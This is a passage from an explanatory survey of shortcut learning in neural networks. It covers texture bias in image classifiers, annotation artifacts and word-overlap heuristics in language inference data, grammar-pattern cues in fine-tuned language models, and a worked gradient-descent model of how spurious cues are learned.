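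| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape share in conflicts | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger augmentation and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

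The first step did not lower ImageNet accuracy, but the later ones did. A developer who chose among these five networks by ImageNet score would pick the second, which still relies mostly on texture. Network design mattered less, since replacing convolution with attention, which weighs parts of the image according to their content, hardly changed the shape share.

Hermann and colleagues also froze a trained AlexNet and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape or the texture of a mixed image from the activity of the network's last convolutional layer. The classifier got 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures right. A network that usually classifies images by texture can still carry a lot of information about shape.

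### Three objections to the mixed images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to how the original experiment set shape against texture.

Their first objection is that the texture pictures also contained colour and local shape. For objects with no characteristic surface, such as bottles, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many of them side by side. A network that labels a boat covered in this pattern "bottle" may be recognising the small bottles.

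The texture also filled the background, while the shape appeared only once. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over an image, so the texture could contribute more of it. A control in the original paper partly supports this objection, since the networks preferred texture less strongly when it filled only the object's silhouette against a white background. Geirhos and colleagues thought those images were harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly distinct.

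The last objection is that people answered by clicking on small icons that showed the outline of each kind of object, which may have nudged them towards shape. Another control seems to count against this but can't rule it out. The experimenters told people to ignore shape and answer by texture, and they still often chose the shape, but they were clicking on the same icons.

### Removing one cue at a time

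Burgert and colleagues took away one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall layout, or global shape, but leaves many parts intact. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts, disrupting local shape. A filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges reduces texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names.

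The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
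| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. With a newer training recipe that used longer training and stronger augmentation, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy without local shape. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that training matters a great deal. But the recipe didn't help every design, and the small network MobileNetV3 kept only 22% of its accuracy without local shape.

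The photographs were unusually easy, because Burgert and colleagues chose mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture, but texture mattered more than it had in the easier photographs, perhaps because so many of the classes are similar animals. Some classes, including corn, zebras and stone walls, depended unusually little on local shape.

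A more serious problem is that the alterations weren't equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. In a control with an 8 by 8 grid, Burgert and colleagues drew only the grid lines on the intact picture, and the standard ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 after a full shuffle. The lines alone therefore caused nearly half of the loss. They also interrupt some real contours, so not all of their effect is an artefact, but 28% probably overstates how much this network needs local shape.

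### Preference and reliance

The results of the two experiments could both be exactly right, because they measure different things. The mixed images measure preference, or which cue a model follows when two conflict, while removing a cue measures reliance, or how much the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on that cue.

A network can have a strong preference for texture while relying on it very little. Suppose a network can identify 90% of animals from their fur alone and 90% from their outline alone, and gives fur slightly more weight. It will label nearly every image of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", but if the fur in ordinary photographs is smoothed away, it will still identify 90% of the animals from their outlines. The shape information that Hermann and colleagues found inside AlexNet could be used in the same way when texture is missing.

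Training can also make a network prefer shape without making it depend more on an image's overall layout. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests a network that was trained on the repainted ImageNet and prefers shape when shape and texture conflict. When the experimenters shuffled patches of ordinary images, its accuracy fell about as fast as that of a standard network.

### Replies in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agreed that the mixed images were poor. When ordinary convolutional networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, on average. People often disagreed about which texture they were seeing. Kim and colleagues also objected to the score because a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same 80% shape share as one that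 identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

They built new images from classes with a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture. ResNet-50's texture share was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, which partly supports Burgert and colleagues. But the new images present each cue by itself, so this number measures how well a network can use a cue when it has nothing else, not which cue it prefers when the two conflict or how much it relies on either in an ordinary photograph. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones made better use of both cues.

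Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) directly challenged the new ranking in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A network may lose more accuracy after one alteration than after another because the first destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories. To account for this, they describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They then measure the damage done by an alteration as 1 − J(altered)/J(original), which is zero when the categories remain as separable as before.

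Jiang and colleagues reduced texture by blurring and distorted shape by warping the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found, and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

The reversal is not decisive. Blurring softens edges too, and in the paper's own check it weakened one of the two measures of shape by more than 40%. Jiang and colleagues also altered the images differently from Burgert and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference in results. Their measure of "equal damage" depends on hand-designed features, which may not capture the information a trained network uses. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and images they tested.

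*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, an ICML 2026 paper, defends a narrower form of the original claim. It compares both kinds of test on simple, tightly controlled images and finds that standard convolutional networks favor texture over global shape when the two conflict. It argues that earlier studies mistook sensitivity to local contours for use of the whole shape. This fits much of what Burgert and colleagues measured, since their standard ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on global shape. Whether such networks rely more on local shape or on texture is still open.

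### Whether texture is a shortcut

A shortcut fails when a spurious correlation breaks, but the correlation between elephants and wrinkled skin isn't obviously spurious. An elephant keeps its skin, as well as its outline, when it walks from grassland onto a beach. The angler's fingers are a clearer case of a spurious correlation. They predict "tench" because people often photograph the fish while holding it, and a tench under water has no fingers around it.

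People's preference for shape makes texture a spurious cue only if "spurious" means a cue that people wouldn't use. A better test is whether the cue will still work where someone plans to use the network. The standard ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 22.4% of sketches of the same classes. Its reliance on surface detail is a shortcut for someone who wants to classify drawings, but someone who sorts clear photographs of live animals may have no reason to object to it.

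In some tasks, texture largely defines the answer. Burgert and colleagues repeated their removal test on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those for satellite and aerial images depended on texture more than the others, which makes sense when the classes include farmland and housing, which are hard to identify from their outlines.

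The medical networks varied more, but most lost a lot of accuracy without colour. Colour can be a real sign of disease in skin or tissue, but it can also depend on how a laboratory stained a slide. Removing colour would therefore lower a network's accuracy whether it had learned to recognise the disease or the laboratory.

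## Annotation artifacts and sentence patterns in language data

Many language datasets contain shortcuts because people wrote the examples to fit answers chosen in advance. The best-studied cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides how the second (the hypothesis) relates to the first (the premise). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true.

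To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed photo captions to paid online workers and asked them to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers had fallen into habits. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one was that the woman was selling sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one was that she was *not* taking money for them. These hypotheses illustrate the common habits of making details vaguer, adding a purpose and adding a negation.

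Across the corpus, "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction, "outdoors" and "animal" with entailment, and "tall" and "sad" with neutral sentences. "Cat" was associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Neutral sentences also tended to be longer. The instructions may have caused some of these patterns, since their example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose. No single word helped much in predicting the label, and even the most common of these words appeared in only about 8% of the sentences with its label.

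Researchers call these traces annotation artifacts. The worker started with the label and chose words to fit it, so the cue is an effect of the answer, like the jerk of the questioner's head that prompted Clever Hans to stop. The word "not" does affect the meaning, since deleting it from the sentence about the sticks would remove the contradiction, but it can't settle the answer without the premise. If the caption had also said that the woman was taking no money, the same hypothesis would follow from it. The problem is how often each word goes with each label, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any single example wrong.

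### Classifiers that never saw the premise

An inference label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that reads only one of them should do little better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, based only on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test right, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline. The X-ray models that scored well from the name of a finding alone failed a similar test.

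In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network that saw only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. Other ways of building a dataset can also produce such gains. On one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, the network scored 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system scored 80.6% with it.

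A model that scores well on only part of the input isn't always using a shortcut. Poliak and colleagues point out that a reader can sometimes use world knowledge to judge a hypothesis by itself, for instance if it describes something impossible. But a model that relies on the word "nobody" isn't using such knowledge. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) suggests that contradictions are the easiest to identify from the hypothesis alone. Its hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions, compared with 0.62 for neutral sentences and 0.58 for entailments.

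To find out whether models that read both sentences also used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of the three leading models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap probably overstates the effect of the artifacts, because some of the hard examples may be hard for other reasons. The model must also have learned something from the premise, since 72.7% is far above chance.

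The gap is now much smaller. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, split MultiNLI the same way, using a hypothesis-only classifier about as accurate as the one from 2018. They prompted OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, without training it for the task, and it scored 93.6% on the easy part and 87.4% on the hard part.

Replacing the paid workers with language models doesn't remove the artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypotheses also did well on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the models seem to share patterns of their own.

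### Word overlap and the HANS test

A system that reads both the premise and the hypothesis can still compare them crudely. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. The rule is right that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail it.

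The overlap rule predicts entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, it is right in 2,158 of the examples where it applies and wrong in 261, an accuracy of 89%. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network could handle those by learning a second crude rule about negation. Training penalizes the overlap rule only slightly, because even a perfect alternative would gain only those 261 of the 392,702 training examples, less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

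McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which the rule is right only half the time. Its 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from 30 templates, cover the general rule and two special cases. In the subsequence case, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply "The actor danced". In the constituent case, that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to imply "The artist slept".

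BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 84% on MultiNLI after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). On HANS it got at least 95% right in each category where the overlap rule gives the correct answer, but only 4% to 16% where it doesn't, while guessing would have scored 50%. When the hypothesis simply swapped the subject and the object, BERT always answered that it followed from the premise. HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Online workers got only 76% right, but their errors were spread evenly over the two answers, whereas nearly all of BERT's came from wrongly answering that the hypothesis followed.

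When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same 30 sentence types as HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%, with no loss on MultiNLI. When they left some types out of the added data, the results on those types were mixed. When they left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, for example, BERT got none of those right, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the remaining passives, namely that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

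Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested larger models on HANS by prompting them without fine-tuning. The table shows the models' accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS examples where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

| Model | MultiNLI | General overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned (2019) | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
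| Llama 2 13B | 54% | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 84% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 100% | 74% | 80% |

GPT-4 was far more accurate than BERT on HANS, even though the two were about equally accurate on MultiNLI, so MultiNLI accuracy alone misses a large difference between them. Size alone didn't reliably improve HANS accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues put three solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B scored below 4% in all three HANS categories. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score from 80% to 94% but lowered its subsequence score from 74% to 61%.

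GPT-4 had more trouble with negation. Yuan and colleagues added an obvious truth, such as "and green is not red", to the end of MultiNLI hypotheses, which leaves the right answer unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The strangeness of the sentences may explain part of the drop, because repeated additions without negation, such as "and red is red", lowered accuracy to 67%. Scores from these 2023 and 2024 models are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

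### Arguments with the cue words balanced

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) investigated a score that seemed too high on a task where a system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

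BERT's best run scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% of people without training in the task, even though the model had only 1,210 training examples and no obvious source for the background knowledge the arguments require. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on only the two candidate statements, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71.2%.

The strongest single cue was "not". In 64% of the data, only one of the two candidates contained the word, and that candidate was right 61% of the time. In the test set, it was right only 52% of the time, so "not" can't explain much of BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words such as "is", "do" and "are". BERT depended on "not" less than simpler networks did, and had apparently learned to combine several cues.

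They then removed the advantage of all such cues at once. For each example they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other candidate the right one. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the connecting statement must be that all other search engines redirect to it. A rule that looks only at the candidates picks the same one in both versions, so it is right exactly once and scores 50%, whatever words it uses. (Researchers have since edited training examples in pairs on the same principle.)

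BERT, trained on the original data, had a median score of 50.5% on the balanced test, and its best run scored 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion is fair for BERT trained on 1,210 examples, but the result doesn't show what a larger model could learn.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) has since evaluated larger models, up to GPT-4.1, on the original test as one of 46 argumentation tasks, and averages the score with those for four other reasoning tasks. Even a high score on the original test would not answer Niven and Kao's question, because the test's cue words are still unbalanced.

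### One sentence pattern for each subject

A cue in language can be something other than a word. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model can learn to associate a subject area with a grammatical pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two names or terms, such as a place and its country or a person and an occupation. They treated each kind of fact as a subject area, or domain, and gave it its own single sentence pattern.

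The wording was deliberately vague. For countries, one version was that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, which the model had to supply. This phrase doesn't mention geography, since that might have given the subject away.

Shaib and colleagues then varied the wording in four ways. They replaced words with synonyms, replaced words with opposites, filled the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech, and paraphrased the sentence so that its pattern changed. They also put each fact into the pattern of a different domain, for instance a place and its country into the pattern for genres. The table shows the share of correct answers for OLMo-2 13B Instruct, the largest model.

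| Wording | Domain's own pattern | Another domain's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Scores for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters also dropped, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51 respectively. Larger models scored higher on paraphrases in the right domain (0.53 for the smallest and 0.84 for the largest), but their scores still fell with the wrong pattern. The versions without instruction training gave similar results.

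Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious correlation between grammar and domain, and that grammar can override meaning. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to accept because the sentences contained so little meaning to override. In training, only the sentence pattern showed which fact the model had to supply. In one sampled error, a sentence about Catalonia used the pattern for what kind of thing something is, and the model answered "province". The scoring counted this as wrong because the expected answer was Spain, although "province" is a sensible answer to the question this pattern had stood for throughout training.

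The result with opposites is also weaker than it looks. The published example changes several words at once, so the place "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking detachment from something means, if anything, being attached to it, so two of the changes roughly cancel out. A model that still answers with the country may not have ignored the meaning.

The random words are also evidence against a purely grammatical explanation. They preserved the sequence of parts of speech, yet accuracy fell to 0.13. If that sequence alone had triggered the answer, accuracy should have stayed high. The models evidently also needed wording that was close to fluent and familiar.

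Finally, the experiment paired each topic with its own sentence pattern, so no training example contradicted the cue, just as the stars and moons always appeared in their own corners. Real text about geography comes in thousands of patterns, most of which also occur in text about music or medicine. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a sentence pattern into a cue, but not how often ordinary training data does so.

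### Looking for the pattern effect in existing models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, which fits many examples into a limited number of prompt templates. OLMo-2-7B was trained on FlanV2, but it is unknown whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick were, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative.

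One study compared models' accuracy at labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral on in-domain and cross-domain templates, after replacing words with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini's was 1.00 and 0.44. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On a version of SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.44 and 0.21, while Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy hardly changed, at 0.84 and 0.81.

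These differences are hard to interpret because of how Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates. Without access to the full training data, they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. Replacing a few words of a prompt with synonyms usually doesn't change whether the model answers correctly, so any model that is sensitive to phrasing would show a gap, whether or not it had learned to associate grammar with a subject. The samples also seem to have been small, since Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on the tweets are all multiples of one sixth and GPT-4o-mini's are all multiples of one eighth.

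The scores also do not closely match the pattern that Shaib and colleagues set out as the sign of this shortcut. A model that follows grammar should do well in-domain even when the instructions no longer make sense. But OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on the data, scored 0.15 on the tweets when the instructions contained random words. The results are good evidence that the phrasing of an instruction can greatly change the answer, but weak evidence that a link between grammar and subject is the reason. None of the models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

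### Measuring reliance in small models

Researchers can measure reliance on a cue more cleanly if they add the cue themselves. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned the small models Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to label sentences as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the training examples, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and left the rest unchanged.

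When trained without the cue, Llama got 93.2% of ordinary test sentences right. When 99% of the training examples contained the cue, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Even when only 90% of the examples contained the cue, Llama scored 14 points lower on ordinary sentences than on sentences with the cue.

Speaker labels did less harm as a cue. When Singh put "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones, Gemma still got 84.2% of ordinary sentences right at a share of 99%. To explain the difference, Singh trained two linear classifiers on each layer of a network's internal activity, one to detect the sentiment and one to detect the cue. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in that activity. The two directions became partly aligned for capitals but stayed almost at right angles for the speaker labels,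 even though the cue classifier could easily detect the labels. A network can encode a cue that has little influence on its answer, just as networks that relied mainly on texture still encoded information about shape.

Singh then trained both models with a penalty for alignment. Accuracy without the cue rose by exactly 10.0 points for each model, both in the capitals test and in a test based on word overlap in MultiNLI. The four identical gains are a strange coincidence. Singh used only one random seed, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

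Models fine-tuned on artificial data may also be using shortcuts when they do well on newer kinds of test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that an earlier study found dramatic gains after fine-tuning models on synthetic causal problems, but did not investigate whether the models had learned to reason or had found a shortcut.

### Larger models without the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured reliance in eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, by deleting whole classes of words. Without its nouns, the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks becomes "A is not taking for any of her". A person could hardly judge it, but the "not" is still there. They calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

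R = 100 × (score after deletion − chance) / (score before deletion − chance)

The seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool strong models and so had less room for the usual habits. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. Reasoning may change the pattern, but this result comes from one model on 400 examples per task.

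Memorization could explain the high figures, since MultiNLI is old and widely copied and the models may have seen its answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of two of their models, and found text from 21% of MultiNLI's premises and from more than 70% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI. The models were no more robust on examples whose premises appeared in that data than on the others.

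For a more direct test, they made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across the models.

| | MultiNLI style | Without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
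| Advantage kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its advantage on examples in MultiNLI's style than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models tested on this version kept less of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. No model could have seen the MultiNLI-style examples before, so memorization can't explain this reversal, but reliance on cue words can.

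A model can also stay accurate when words are missing without relying on a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from biomedical yes-or-no questions, and the models they tested kept 64% to 89% of their advantage. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions alone, so the models had probably already learned the answers.

Deleting nouns shows what a model relies on when it has little else, but it may rely on other information when the sentence is whole. On intact sentences, each model's accuracy was only 1 to 5 points lower without the usual cues, and some of that difference may have other causes, since the cue-free hypotheses were longer and most had only one human check. These models can clearly draw the inference without the cues. The eight models don't include the most capable ones of late 2026, but they are far stronger than the fine-tuned BERT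 that scored 84% on MultiNLI and never detected when the subject and object were swapped.

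## Why gradient descent adopts the easier cue and then keeps it

Gradient descent can adopt a shortcut even when a perfect alternative is available and the training data penalise the shortcut. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

Each case has a label y and a non-causal cue a, each either +1 or −1, and the cue agrees with the label with probability α. The model receives two numbers, β_c·y for the causal cue and β_s·a for the non-causal one. In this example, the causal cue always matches the label. The constants β_c and β_s set how large each cue is in the input, much as a background may fill more of a photograph than the animal does. The model multiplies the two numbers by its weights, w_c and w_s, adds the results, and answers with the sign of the sum.

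Multiplying that sum by y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The margin is β_c·w_c + β_s·w_s for an ordinary example, where the cue agrees with the label, and β_c·w_c − β_s·w_s for a minority example, where the cue disagrees. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is cross-entropy for two labels. Under this loss, each example pulls on the weights with strength σ(−margin), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The pull is close to 1 for an example the model gets confidently wrong, ½ at a margin of zero, and close to 0 for one it gets confidently right.

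### The first step

When both weights are zero, every example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by ½. All examples push w_c up. A fraction α of them push w_s up and the rest push it down, for a net fraction of 2α − 1. The first step therefore changes (w_c, w_s) in proportion to (β_c, β_s(2α − 1)).

With β_c = 1, β_s = 3 and α = 0.95, the first gradient step gives the causal cue and the shortcut weights proportional to 1 and 2.7. The margin is then proportional to 1 + 3 × 2.7 = 9.1 on an ordinary example and 1 − 3 × 2.7 = −7.1 on a minority example. The model therefore gets every minority example wrong after one step, although the causal cue alone would classify them all correctly.

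The difference in size between the cues causes this. If both cues had size 1, the first step would be proportional to (1, 0.9), giving the minority examples a small positive margin. With β_s = 3, the first step leaves them misclassified unless α is below about 0.56.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar result for very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats such a network as linear in its parameters. If the strength of the spurious feature, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature, the expected margin early in training is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority one. In the two-weight model, strength corresponds to the square of a cue's size, so the comparison is 8.1 against 1. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet-50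 on Waterbirds, a collection of images of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

### What happens with more training

If α = 1, no training example contradicts the cue. Every example pulls the weights in the direction (1, 3), so they keep that direction throughout training. When the weights reach c(1, 3), an ordinary example has a margin of 10c, while a conflicting case seen after training would have a margin of (1 − 9)c = −8c. More training increases c and makes the model more confidently wrong about such a case. Putting all the weight on the causal cue would also fit the training data, but no example pulls the weights that way.

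If α = 0.95, the minority examples eventually correct the model. The table shows how the weights change during full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Weight on causal cue | Weight on non-causal cue | Margin, ordinary examples | Margin, minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
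| 300 | 2.14 | 0.58 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

By step 30, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 86% for each minority example. Each of these examples pulls with a strength of 0.86, while the pull of each ordinary example has fallen to 0.06 because the model already fits it. Ordinary examples are 19 times as common, so their combined pull is still slightly larger. Shortly after step 50, the combined pull of the minority examples becomes larger, and the weight on the non-causal cue begins to fall.

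The model gets the minority examples wrong until about step 230. Until then, its accuracy stays at 95%, which is what the non-causal cue achieves alone, so a developer who watched only accuracy might conclude that training had finished. If the minority examples are five times rarer (α = 0.99), the model takes roughly 1,500 steps to get them right.

The weight on the non-causal cue settles at ln(α/(1 − α))/(2β_s), or 0.49 here, rather than returning to zero, while the weight on the causal cue keeps growing slowly. The trained model gets every training case right, but it would still use the non-causal cue if the causal cue were faint or hidden in a later case.

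### Simple cues and complex ones

A cue can also be easier because it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of a cue. Their simplest cue is a number that is positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the labels. In a more complex cue, the labels alternate in five or seven bands along the number line, so the network needs four or six thresholds.

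Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data with one simple cue and many five-band cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all the complex cues among the test cases did not change the networks' accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when the simple cue was shuffled. One wide network relied only on the simple cue even when 249 complex cues were available. The researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

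The same thing happened with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. Each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, so this case is like the two-weight model at α = 1.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and combined it with seven-band cues that predicted all of them. The networks could reach 100% accuracy with the seven-band cues alone, but when the simple cue was present they relied on it entirely and scored about 95% on new cases, even after an extensive search for better training settings. Gradient descent kept the simple cue even though the environment punished it, since using the seven-band cues would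 have scored five points more.

These networks scored 98% or more on the training cases themselves. They had presumably memorised most of the exceptions individually, and a memorised exception no longer changes the weights. The two-weight model can't memorise exceptions, which is one reason it eventually corrects itself.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data, learns the simple cue and barely changes its weights for a three-band cue. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) gave a more general definition of a feature and established the bias for networks of this kind. Shah and colleagues ran their experiments on data designed to separate simple cues from complex ones, and they only conjecture that the bias is as extreme in natural data.

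With more than two cues, networks seem to favour them in a fairly stable order. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple figures whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on figures whose cues disagreed. If a small blue triangle has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, the network's answer shows which cue it uses.

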